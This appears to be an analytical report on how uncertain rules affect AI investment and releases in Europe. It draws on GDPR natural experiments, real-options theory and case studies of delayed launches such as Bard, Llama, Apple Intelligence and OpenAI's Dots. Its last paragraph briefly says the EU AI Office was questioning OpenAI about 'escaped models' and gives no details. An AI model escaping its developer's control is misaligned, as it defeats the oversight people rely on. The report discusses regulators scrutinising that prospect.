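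Most evidence on how companies respond to uncertain rules comes from energy and climate policy. Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Firms Invest Green*, asked 830 German manufacturers to judge hypothetical projects that would cut their carbon emissions. They randomly varied the expected price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide and the range around that price. Raising the expected price from €50 to €175 made firms much more willing to invest, but widening the range from zero to plus or minus 100% cancelled the whole gain. Firms that saw a high risk of policy reversal responded only about half as strongly to the price. This last result is weaker evidence because the researchers could not randomly assign firms' beliefs about that risk.

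Data on actual spending also support this, though less clearly. A talk at the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, reported that the green share of German firms' capital spending fell from 16% to 10.4% after a court ruling cast doubt on the government's commitment to the green transition. The firms still had access to credit and continued their other investment, which suggests they had lost confidence in the policy. offshoreWIND.biz's *Germany* describes a single case of the energy company EnBW putting off a €1.5 billion decision on a wind farm until legislators had finished amending an energy law.

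The effect on AI is probably smaller than in these examples. A carbon price directly affects the profits of a green project, and a wind farm may depend on the terms set by one energy law. A frontier developer sells worldwide, and few of its investments depend so heavily on a single EU rule.

### Which decisions a developer can undo

A developer's exposure to uncertain rules depends on what it would lose by changing course and how long it has committed itself.

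| Decision | What the developer cannot recover | Horizon | Value of waiting for a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model through its own service | Compliance costs, and fines for what it has already done | Weeks to months | Low, unless the possible fine is large |
| Release a model's weights for download | Control over every copy | Permanent | High if the rule concerns misuse |
| Adapt a feature for Europe | Engineers' time | Weeks to months | Low |
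| Open an office | Part of the lease, and the costs of hiring and dismissal | A few years | Moderate |
| Sign a multi-year compute contract | Promised payments, minus whatever it can resell | Several years | High if the capacity has no other use |
| Build a data centre | Most of the construction and grid costs | Decades for the building, a few years for the chips | High if the rule affects the site |

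The option to resell can greatly increase the value of building now. If the developer in the example could sell the data centre after an unfavourable rule and limit its loss to €0.5 billion, building now would be worth €1.25 billion, slightly more than waiting two years at 10%. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* states more generally that the option to get out later raises the incentive to invest now, while the option to expand later lowers it. A clause that lets a developer resell computing capacity can therefore remove some of the incentive to wait that an unclear law creates.

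The AI Act's duties for GPAI models apply to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they train them. Building a data centre in Sweden to serve American customers, for example, doesn't create those duties. Uncertainty about the Act should therefore affect decisions about releasing models in Europe more than decisions about where to build data centres. It could still indirectly affect a data centre built for European customers, if the law reduced what the developer could sell them.

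A release is the easiest large decision to reverse, as OpenAI showed when it blocked Italian users within a day. In theory, a developer should release first and withdraw if the rule goes against it. The main reason to hesitate is that withdrawing a model doesn't cancel a fine for the time it was available. A developer may also need more time to finish its compliance work, but that delay would occur even if the rules were clear.

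A company can also commit in stages. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how businesses adopt AI, finds that a company can learn from a small trial while leaving the larger decision open. A developer could similarly open a small office before a large one, or reserve land and a grid connection before it orders chips. Following earlier work, the paper cautions that a staged decision is a real option only if the company has a secure right to continue, a limit on its losses and a genuine choice at the next stage. A land reservation that obliges the developer to start building within a year, before the rule is known, does not meet these conditions.

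### Power, chips and capital

Rules may matter little for a data centre compared with its other constraints. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) lists permits, water, land, local opposition and queues for grid connections. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of all electricity in 2024, and contracted demand could raise that to 31% by 2034, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). If a site has to wait four years for power, a developer loses nothing by waiting two of those years for a law.

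The theory supports this objection. News about a rule has value only if it could change the decision. If an unfavourable rule would cut the project's gain from €3 billion to €2.8 billion, the developer would build in either case, so it has no reason to wait. Most AI Act duties look closer to this case than to the €2 billion loss in the example. The Commission expected its whole AI Omnibus proposal to save a few hundred million euros, which is small next to the cost of one large data centre.

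Uncertainty about technology also gives waiting an option value. Bernanke mentioned the choice between buying the current generation of computers and waiting for a better one, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* warns that developers may finance buildings for longer than the chips inside will stay competitive. An investor who hesitates over a European site may be waiting for news about chips or demand, even if they publicly cite regulation.

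But part of the power constraint comes from regulation, because governments decide who may connect to the grid, how long a permit takes and how much water a site may use. So for a data centre, the uncertain rules that matter most are probably in energy and planning law. The objection is also much weaker for model releases, because a developer with a finished model already has the chips and the capital, and the law may be the main remaining obstacle.

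### Laws that arrive out of date

A slow law may be obsolete by the time it applies. Neither the GDPR nor the first draft of the AI Act was written with general-purpose AI models in mind, so a company that prepared carefully for either one would have prepared partly for the wrong technology.

During negotiation, legislators can still update a law's text, as they did when they added GPAI models to the AI Act. The preparation period after adoption helps companies most with planning, but it is also when the final text can fall behind the technology.

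*Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) calculates the cost of a similar trade-off. In its example, a government wants a company to make an investment that costs 6 and earns 1 in each of two periods, so the company needs a subsidy of 4 to break even. Each unit of subsidy costs the government 1 in good times and 2 in bad times, and the two are equally likely. The cheapest promise is 8 in good times and nothing in bad times, which costs the government 4 on average. But the company would then wait to find out whether times are good before investing. To make it invest at once, the government has to promise 5 in good times and 3 in bad times. The average subsidy is still 4, but the average cost rises to 5.5 because the government now has to pay part of the subsidy in bad times, when each unit costs it twice as much.

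Legislators face the same problem with AI laws, except that the source of change is technology rather than the public finances. If they promise not to change a rule, companies can invest with confidence, but the rule may no longer suit the technology when it applies. Promising to keep the rule up to date gives companies a reason to wait for the update before investing.

Precise rules become outdated fastest. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, for example, soon covered far more models than the Commission had expected. A duty to use "state-of-the-art" evaluation stays current for longer but gives developers less guidance. The AI Act tries to avoid this trade-off by setting the broad duty in law and leaving the details to a code and to acts the Commission can change in months. This keeps the details current but makes the content of the rules less predictable.

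An outdated law is also unstable, because companies expect it to be amended. The pending GDPR amendment on AI training is an example. For frontier models, years of notice therefore help mostly with duties that would make sense for any model, such as keeping records, securing the weights and reporting incidents. Makers of slower-changing products, such as medical scanners, benefit much more from early notice.

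### Investing before the rule is settled

Some companies invest before the rules are settled. While the rules of the EU's emissions trading system were still uncertain, Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied companies that made up 80% of Germany's power generation industry. They found three motives for not postponing investment: securing scarce resources before competitors did, making better use of existing resources, and responding to outside pressure. The first motive applies directly to AI, where good sites with available power are scarce.

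A company may also invest early to influence the rule. The basic theory leaves this out because it assumes that companies cannot affect legislators' choices. In the data centre example, with a two-year wait and delay costing 40% a year, building now is better than waiting if it raises the chance of a favourable rule from 50% to 56%. If delay costs 10% a year, building now would have to raise that chance to 65%. A developer that employs people in a country can expect its government to listen, and France's defence of Mistral during the AI Act negotiations shows that a single company can matter.

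For most developers, though, one data centre is unlikely to shift the position of 27 governments and a parliament by that much. Building early can also weaken a company's bargaining position, because once the data centre is built, the company can no longer credibly threaten to put it elsewhere. Cheaper methods, such as lobbying, helping to draft a code or publishing a safety framework that regulators later copy, offer similar influence without the risk of a €2 billion loss.

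## Natural experiments: what the GDPR did to investment and innovation

The GDPR began to apply on a single day, 25 May 2018, in one part of the world, so economists can use it to estimate what a large EU digital law does to companies. They use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Europe after that day with the change in a place outside the EU, usually the United States. They need the second place because much else changed in those years, and data from Europe alone would not separate the law's effect from those other changes.

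Suppose European start-ups closed 100 funding deals a month before a law and 90 after it, while American start-ups went from 200 to 220, a rise of 10%. If European deals would have grown at the same rate without the law, there would have been 110 of them. The estimated effect of the law is therefore a fall of 18%, from 110 to 90, although the actual number of European deals fell by only 10%.

The method assumes that the two regions would have moved in parallel without the law. Researchers can check whether they moved in parallel before the law, but not whether they would have continued to. The method also assumes that the law did not affect the comparison group, which is not quite true of the GDPR. American companies with European users have to comply too, which makes the estimated effect too small. But if the law led investors to move money from Europe to America, the estimate is too large.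 In the example, if ten of the American deals would have gone to Europe without the law, the number of American deals would have grown by only 5%, and the true effect on Europe would be a fall of 14%.

### Fewer deals for European start-ups

Jia, Jin and Wagman estimated in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018) that the GDPR led EU start-ups to close 17.6% fewer deals a week, but they had only about four months of data from after it began to apply. They later put the fall at 26.1%, using data from January 2014 to April 2019, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was larger for start-ups that rely heavily on data (31%) and for early-stage deals (34%), and larger in the first six months than in the next six.

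*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 to examine which investors cut back. American-led deals in EU start-ups fell by 20.6% relative to the comparison group. EU-led deals fell by 13%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Deals in the two regions had moved in parallel until April 2016, when the EU adopted the GDPR.

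The researchers calculate that the EU lost $1.58 billion of American investment a year. This figure is much less certain than the fall in the number of deals, because the estimate behind it has a margin of error wide enough to include a loss of $3 billion or no loss at all.

Other events could also explain part of the gap. The study counts Britain as part of the EU, and British voters chose to leave two months after the GDPR's adoption. The United States cut its corporate tax rate at the start of 2018, which made American companies more attractive just before the GDPR applied.

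Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) deal with much of this problem in a revised version of the paper. They measure the gap between industries that use a lot of personal data and industries that use little, and compare how it changed in Europe and America. This comparison removes the effect of any event that affected all European start-ups equally, as Brexit might have. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2% in the European industries that use a lot of personal data. The true effect could be larger, since industries that use little personal data also had to comply.

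*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (NBER, 2025) finds that US venture investors' retreat from the EU eased over time. Its data end in 2019, so they cannot show whether the retreat ended.

### Apps that left and apps that never came

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Until late 2017, about 100,000 apps disappeared from the store each quarter. In the second quarter of 2018, 600,000 did, and by the end of that year the number available had fallen by about a third. The number of new apps fell by 47% after the GDPR took effect.

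The apps that left around the deadline were mostly obscure, with a combined market share of about 3%. The new apps that were never launched probably mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

This study has no proper comparison group. The researchers tried to use apps from six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, but those apps disappeared at about the same rate as European ones. They conclude that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but the same pattern would appear if the GDPR had little to do with the disappearances.

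Privacy researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps and then, by their account, carried out the first large clean-up in its store's ten-year history. The number of apps in Google's store began to drop sharply about two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies but thought the relevant changes came too early or too late to explain the spike.

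The Oxford objection seriously weakens the result on exits. Janßen and colleagues found that apps asking for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave as apps that asked for none, which is consistent with the GDPR causing the exits. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which could produce the same pattern.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because the number of new apps on Apple's store also halved by late 2018, but it could still reflect a maturing market. The researchers' survey of 650 German developers in October 2019 gives more direct evidence of the GDPR's effect. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already gone out of business.

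### Small effects on established companies

Established companies seem to have lost much less. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues) used cloud computing records to compare EU firms with similar American ones. The EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and the data they processed by 15%, as they would have if data had become 22% more expensive. But their total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small input for most firms compared with computation.

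*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies around the world by how much they depend on EU markets. It found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% after the GDPR began to apply, but their sales did not. An earlier version, *The GDPR effect*, had put the loss for all exposed companies at 8% of profits and 2% of sales. Such a large revision shows how much these estimates depend on the choice of sample and controls.

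The published figure agrees well with the cloud data. For a company with a 10% profit margin, a 2.1% fall in profits corresponds to a cost increase of about 0.2%, within the range that Demirer and colleagues found.

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, reports one study in which websites' page views and online sales revenue fell by 12% after the GDPR took effect. Part of this fall may reflect missing data, since websites often can't count visitors who refuse tracking.

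### The timing of the effects

Most of the measured effects of the GDPR came later than the theory of investment under uncertainty suggests. According to that theory, companies should react before a law applies. A start-up that raised money in late 2016 would spend most of its life under the GDPR, so an investor who expected the law to be costly already had reason to hold back.

| Outcome | Between adoption and application, 2016–2018 | After application in May 2018 |
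|---|---|---|
| EU deals led by American investors | No significant change | Down 21% |
| Deals in data-related start-ups | No effect found | Down 31% |
| Deals in consumer-facing start-ups | Already down | Down by more than in business-facing start-ups |
| Deals in business-facing start-ups | No effect found | Down |
| New apps on Google's store | Falling as the date approached | Down 47% |

None of these studies can measure the effect of the 2012 proposal. The venture data begin in 2014 and the app data in 2016, so any early reaction is already part of the baseline.

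App developers behaved roughly as the theory predicts. A developer deciding whether to build a new app considers its future income, so entry should fall once developers know a costly law is coming. An existing app has already been paid for, so its owner has reason to keep it running until compliance becomes compulsory. Entry started to fall before the law applied, and exits peaked when it took effect, although Google's clean-up may explain much of that peak.

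Investors' behaviour fits the theory less well. Deals fell after May 2018, whereas if investors had been waiting for the GDPR to start, deals should have dipped before then and recovered afterwards. Investors may have paid little attention until the deadline, or the uncertainty that mattered to them may have been about enforcement, which only began in May 2018. American investors' retreat gradually eased, which fits the second explanation because they could by then see what authorities did, but it also fits a market getting used to higher costs.

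News about enforcement may have had a separate effect. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compares European and other visitors to the same 1,104 websites. After the French authority fined Google in January 2019, traffic from EU users fell by a further 5.1%. But traffic was already declining, so the fine may have had no effect.

### How companies used the two years

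Many companies prepared late for the GDPR. Jia and colleagues cite a January 2018 report that more than half of mobile apps were not ready, four months before the deadline and 20 months after the final text was published. Janßen and colleagues tracked Google searches for the law, posts on developer forums and edits to its Wikipedia article. All three rose slowly from 2016 and peaked in the quarter when the GDPR began to apply.

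Small companies had a good reason to be late in complying with the GDPR. Many depend on Google, Apple, Facebook or Amazon for advertising, payments or distribution, so they needed to know how those companies would comply. Although the law gave two years' notice, the large platforms published much of this information only in the last month before the deadline. Facebook told businesses on 10 May 2018 that they might need to add a consent banner to their websites, and that each company was responsible for its own compliance. Apple opened its new privacy portal two days before the deadline.

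The platforms probably prepared for much longer than their announcements suggest. Facebook reportedly assigned about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers to the GDPR, according to VoxEU's *how data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, and doubled its EU lobbying budget in 2017.

For many companies, compliance continued well after the deadline. The fall in stored data was gradual, and had reached about 35% seven quarters after the GDPR began to apply, as NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* shows. Companies that had used the transition to finish the job would have shown a drop before May 2018 and little change afterwards.

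Websites changed faster, but some of the changes did not last. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) followed 294 publishers over 21 months and found that the law reduced the number of trackers by about 1.7 per publisher. Janßen and colleagues cite other research which found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers around the deadline and later resumed it. Some companies may have cut back because they expected inspections at the deadline, then gone back to their earlier practices when few took place.

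The GDPR's two-year transition period therefore helped companies more with steps they could take from the legal text alone, such as appointing a data protection officer, than with steps for which they had to wait for a platform, a regulator or a court. AI developers similarly had to wait for the AI Act's Code of Practice in 2025.

### Early evidence on the AI Act

No study yet gives a sound estimate of the AI Act's effect on venture funding or hiring. The best evidence so far concerns share prices. In an event study, researchers use the rest of the market to estimate how a share would normally have moved on a given day, and treat the difference between its actual movement and that estimate as the effect of the news.

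*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, applies this method to the Commission's April 2021 proposal. Companies with both a strong EU presence and fast AI hiring earned higher returns than others when the proposal came out. The effect was stronger for companies working on high-risk AI and for those with previous compliance experience. Neither company size nor lobbying explained it. The researchers conclude that investors value experience with EU regulation.

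This suggests that at least some investors react to a law when they first see a draft, years before it applies, and that a demanding law can protect companies that already know how to deal with regulators. But the study compares companies with each other, so the ranking would look the same if the proposal had hurt every AI company and hurt the experienced ones least. It also cannot measure what investors thought of the GPAI duties, which legislators added later.

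Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measures how much managers and analysts talk about AI on conference calls. Shen argues that uncertainty about AI regulation leads investors to demand higher returns, which would make capital more expensive for AI companies. This argument is about AI regulation in general and does not depend on the AI Act. But the paper also finds that the opportunities AI offers lower the returns investors demand.

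Effects on funding and hiring are harder to isolate because the AI boom began in the middle of the legislative process. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) tested common measures of European AI activity, using the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the event. In three of four comparisons, the groups were already moving apart before the release, so a later gap between them would be weak evidence of an effect. The fourth, on employment growth, showed no earlier divergence and no effect.

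Funding totals can also depend on a handful of deals. In 2025, computing infrastructure received 65% of AI venture capital in Europe as a whole but 28% in the EU's member states, mainly because a single combination of investor and country accounts for most of the European figure. A researcher who compared "European" and American AI funding before and after the Act could find a large effect that was due to one data centre company.

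The AI Omnibus may eventually make a better study possible. At short notice and in the middle of the same boom, it postponed the high-risk duties but not those for GPAI models. Researchers could compare companies subject to each set of duties, although makers of hiring software and makers of frontier models differ in most other ways.

### Strict rules or unclear ones

The GDPR studies measure the combined effect of everything the law did. The law required companies to spend money on lawyers and software, restricted profitable uses of data, and left companies unsure what counted as compliance. A clear law with the same duties would also have had the first two effects, so the estimates don't isolate the effect of unpredictability.

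*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that after the GDPR, deals in EU start-ups fell by 22% for investors from outside the EU, 16% for investors from other member states and 12% for investors from the start-up's own country. A start-up in Berlin has the same duties whoever funds it, so the strictness of the rules alone does not easily explain the gap. Local investors may have had a better idea of how their national authority would behave. American investors also began to join more deals led by Europeans, perhaps because they wanted a partner who understood the rules.

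The researchers acknowledge that the gap may also exist because American investors had better alternatives at home. If the GDPR made every European start-up slightly less profitable, and everyone knew exactly by how much, the investors with the best alternatives would still leave first.

The size of the effects is also weak evidence that uncertainty reduced the number of deals. A rise in production costs of less than 1% seems too small to explain why a fifth or a quarter of deals disappeared, and investors may have feared fines or a ban on the product. The evidence is weak because the cost figure is for established companies, and compliance costs weigh more on small ones. A start-up with five employees that spends €50,000 on legal advice loses a much larger share of its budget than a bank that spends €5 million.

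German app developers cited administrative burdens more often than uncertainty about the law. In the survey by Janßen and colleagues, 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge, 48% named additional costs and 36% said they did not know enough about the details of the law. These answers overlap, since a developer who is unsure what to do will also spend more time and money on compliance.

To isolate the effect of uncertainty, a researcher would need an event that made a rule clearer without making it less strict. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models may be such an event, because it clarified the legal basis for training but did not change the legal test. The experiment would still be imperfect, since a developer that had feared a ban would also have learned from the opinion that the rule was less strict than it had feared.

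### From start-ups to frontier developers

The effects on frontier developers should be smaller than those on most of the companies in these studies. Google and Meta can pay for compliance out of profits, and the cost of a legal team grows much more slowly than the business it serves. Frey told Tech Monitor that large technology companies were also better at getting users' consent and had lobbied heavily while legislators wrote the GDPR. He thinks the law helped them at the expense of smaller firms. An app developer with a few hundred users could leave Europe without losing much, but a frontier developer would give up one of its largest markets.

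The venture studies also measure investment in EU companies, while most frontier developers are American. A fall in American investment in European start-ups doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic would invest less in Europe or release fewer products there. The studies apply more directly to Mistral, a European company founded in 2023 that raised money from American investors early on. Young, data-related companies that needed foreign capital lost the most investment after 2018. However, Mistral's funding rounds have been far larger than the typical deal in the sample, and investors who want a stake in a European frontier developer have few alternatives.

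Frontier developers may be more exposed than the average firm in one respect. Demirer and colleagues found a small effect on costs because most companies can manage with less data, but a developer that had to remove all personal data from its training set might not be able to train a competitive model, however much it spent. For such a company, the main legal risk is an order to stop, like the one OpenAI received in Italy. A study of thousands of ordinary firms will not detect a risk that is rare but very large for a few companies.

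## Release records: which models reached Europe late, and why

Frontier developers release most of their models in the EU as early as in the United States. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. About 11% of these releases reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

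The researchers compared each release with the American one and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap. One model can have several release dates. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then ranked the most capable model in the world, in March 2024. Programmers in the EU could build on it the same day, but the public had to wait 71 days to use it in Anthropic's web app. The delay affected the whole app rather than this particular model, because Anthropic had opened the app in Britain in 2023 but not yet in the EU. The UK never had to wait for a top-ranked model.

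Of the four companies, Meta had the highest share of releases that came late or never, at about 26% in the EU and about 15% in the UK.

The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases across both places. That total seems to count a model twice if it was late in both, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. They tentatively name regulation as the main cause in 56 cases, though not always the only one. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

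Inferring causes from public sources probably somewhat overstates the role of regulation, because a company that is short of chips would rather blame EU rules than admit the shortage. But even if 20 of the 56 attributions were wrong, regulation would still be the main cause in more than half the cases.

The count also gives a minor research model the same weight as a flagship, and a short delay the same weight as a permanent absence. It covers models but not the features that companies build on them, such as the AI-written summaries that open some Google search results. Google launched these summaries in the United States in May 2024, but by April 2025 they had reached only eight EU member states, according to *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025). When CEPA, a think tank, ran the same Google search in Brussels and Washington, only the Washington results opened with a summary.

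Release records don't include models that developers decided not to build because of EU law. They also don't reveal when a developer held a model back everywhere while it finished its European paperwork, because Europe would then get the model at the same time as everyone else. All four companies in the data are American, so some of the gaps may just reflect a habit of launching in the US first. The data doesn't include Mistral, which has no such habit.

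### Why the AI Act barely appears

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than models that handle only text. This is plausible, because a developer can remove names from text more easily than faces from photographs.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed any model, but their data could hardly have shown it. The duties for GPAI models applied during only the last ten of the 96 months, and the data end before the Commission could impose fines. No public release came late to the EU in the first five months of 2026. At most, one can conclude that the duties without fines did not keep models out. Figueiredo notes the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later.

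The Act may have caused some hesitation over features. CEPA describes uncertainty about OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT. The uncertainty arose because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and a model of this kind may be able to recognise emotions in speech. OpenAI later launched the feature in Europe.

### Similar law, different regulators

Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, so comparing delays in the two places comes close to comparing regulators under the same law. The GovAI researchers think the EU had more delays than Britain because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models.

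The clearest example is Meta's plan to train on public posts, which it paused in both the EU and Britain in June 2024. That September, Meta announced that it would resume in Britain, eight months before it started in the EU. The British regulator had not formally approved the plan and said only that it would monitor it. Meta evidently considered that enough to proceed, but in the EU many authorities could object.

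Aggressive enforcement points to strictness and slow clarification to unpredictability, and the EU-UK gap alone can't separate them.

Delays became less common over time. The researchers suggest this happened because regulators clarified the law and because the companies turned from research groups into businesses with proper compliance teams and more to gain from a broad launch. The GDPR's text did not change during this period, so if its strictness had been the only cause, delays should have continued. This is some evidence that uncertainty about the law contributed to the delays, but better compliance teams would have reduced delays under a strict law too.

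The drop is unlikely to be pure luck. If the four companies made 30 public releases in the first five months of 2026 and each still had an 11% chance of reaching the EU late, the chance of no delays would be about 3%. That chance would be higher if companies tend to delay several models at once. This comparison leaves out some of the most capable models because their developers gave them only to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that American security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than EU regulation. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model three months later (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

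Meta may also account for much of the EU-UK gap. The EU had roughly 15 more late or missing releases than the UK. If Meta made 100 of the 375 releases, its gap of 11 percentage points would account for 11 of those 15. The difference might then reflect Meta's relations with European regulators more than the behavior of frontier developers in general. Britain also gets some products earlier because it is English-speaking, and it is not subject to the AI Act or the DMA.

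### Products that came late

Individual cases show more of the reasons for late releases than the totals do. Some of the cases below are products and features rather than models, and Apple is not among the four companies in the GovAI data.

| Product | US release | EU release | Wait | Main law in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's first chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly 4 months | GDPR |
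| Meta AI in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | GDPR |
| Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app | March 2024 | May 2024 | 71 days | Unclear |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | DMA |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Withheld at launch | Unknown | GDPR |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | 2026, with iOS 27 | No date as of June 2026 | Unknown | DMA |
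| Dots, OpenAI's personal assistants | September 2026 | December 2026 | 64 days | Unclear |

Google caused part of Bard's EU delay itself. It announced the launch about a week ahead, and the Irish data protection authority said it had not received enough information about privacy (Gizmodo, *Google Delays Bard AI Launch in the EU Over Privacy Concerns*). Google launched Bard a month later, after telling users more about how it handled their data and giving them more control over it (Akin Gump, *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard*, 2023). A company could have predicted most of these demands from the text of the GDPR.

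#### Meta's multimodal Llama models

Llama is a family of models that Meta lets others download. In July 2024, a month after pausing its training plan, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". ITPro reported in *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* that Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, even though the law there is similar.

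Meta's licence for the first of these models, released that September, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, but Meta released the text-only models of the same generation in Europe. In April 2025, it withheld Llama 4, whose models all handle images, from Europe.

Meta had reason to be cautious, because regulators had not yet settled whether it could train on Europeans' data, and a company cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them. But the licence let Europeans use products that others had built on the withheld models. The restriction therefore mainly affected European programmers and companies, who were also the most likely to complain to Brussels.

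#### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

In 2024 Apple kept Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features built into its devices, off European iPhones, citing "regulatory uncertainties" under the DMA. The DMA requires Apple to open parts of its system to competitors. CEPA explains that this could mean letting users choose other AI services and use Apple's features with other companies' devices. Apple argued that this would endanger users' privacy and security, and asked the Commission how much access it had to give. The features arrived in a software update the following spring.

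The same dispute returned in June 2026 over Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant. Apple complained in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* that regulators had accepted none of its proposals over several months. The Commission blamed Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Apple gave no timeline this time, Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

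Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Macs and its Vision headset. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, but the Commission has designated only the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA. The DMA is therefore a much more convincing explanation than either of the other laws.

Clearer guidance might have shortened the first of Apple's two delays, but it would have done less about the second. In 2024, Apple complained that it did not know what the DMA required. By June 2026, it had spent months learning which designs the Commission would not accept, and the dispute was largely about whether the requirement was reasonable. Apple still could not tell customers when the feature would arrive.

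### Caution or political pressure

Many European policymakers believe that American companies delay products to make a political point, according to CEPA. The companies say they are just being careful.

Meta is the strongest example for policymakers who see withholding models as a lobbying tactic. It publicly announced its decision to withhold a Llama model from Europe two months before the open letter on regulatory certainty, which CEPA reports Meta drafted. The letter warned that Europeans would miss out on technology available elsewhere, and withholding a popular model helped make that true. Jackson reports that in February 2025 Meta said it was ready to take its complaints about EU regulation to the American president.

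Delays are an expensive way to lobby, though, because the EU has about 450 million people. Meta hurt its own product by selling its smart glasses there without their AI features. Several companies also gave in while the GDPR and the DMA stayed the same. Google changed Bard, and Meta and Apple brought their assistants to Europe. The delays involving images and sound also fit a legal explanation better, because a company that only wanted attention could have withheld its text models too.

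A company can easily have both legal and political motives for a delay. If it has to delay a product for legal reasons, it loses nothing by complaining loudly, and may then be in less of a hurry to find a solution. Legal caution probably explains why most of these delays began. Politics may explain some of the publicity, and perhaps part of the length of Meta's delays.

Consumer groups reject the idea that Europeans lose out. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Euronews that a product is not yet safe to sell if its maker cannot guarantee that it obeys the law. Some delays brought improvements. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* lists changes Meta made during its pause, including new filters on its training data and its models' output. Věra Jourová, then a European commissioner, told CEPA that Europe could accept waiting a month or two,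 or even half a year, to be sure that a technology was good for people. Bard and Apple Intelligence arrived within half a year, but Meta AI took three times that long.

John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that he wants policymakers to count late access as a drawback when they design and enforce AI rules. This doesn't conflict with Pant's view, since a delay can have drawbacks and still be worth it.

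### Delays since August 2026

The most prominent delays since the Commission gained its enforcement powers concern personal assistants, which are products built on models. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). These assistants work in the background and can read a user's email and calendar. Subscribers to the Pro plan could use them in the United States but not in Europe (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI Dots*). Swedish Pro customers waited 64 days, according to Techkoll's *Dots har kommit till Sverige* (2026).

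On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland together, according to its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The AI Act does not apply in the UK or Switzerland, so it can explain their wait only if OpenAI wanted a single launch for the whole region. Data protection law is a more plausible explanation, because all these countries have similar laws and the assistants handle a lot of private information.

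Computing capacity may have mattered too. OpenAI cited improved efficiency when it opened Dots to a cheaper plan on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). That explains the cheaper plan better than the European delay, since American Pro customers had been using Dots for two months. Europeans still can't buy things through ChatGPT's wallet, which is limited to American users, according to Schock. A study that counts only model releases would miss both the Dots delay and the wallet restriction.

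OpenAI launched Dots in the EU while the AI Office was questioning the company about escaped models. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that a formal investigation was close. Enforcement of the AI Act may have slowed this release but did not stop it.

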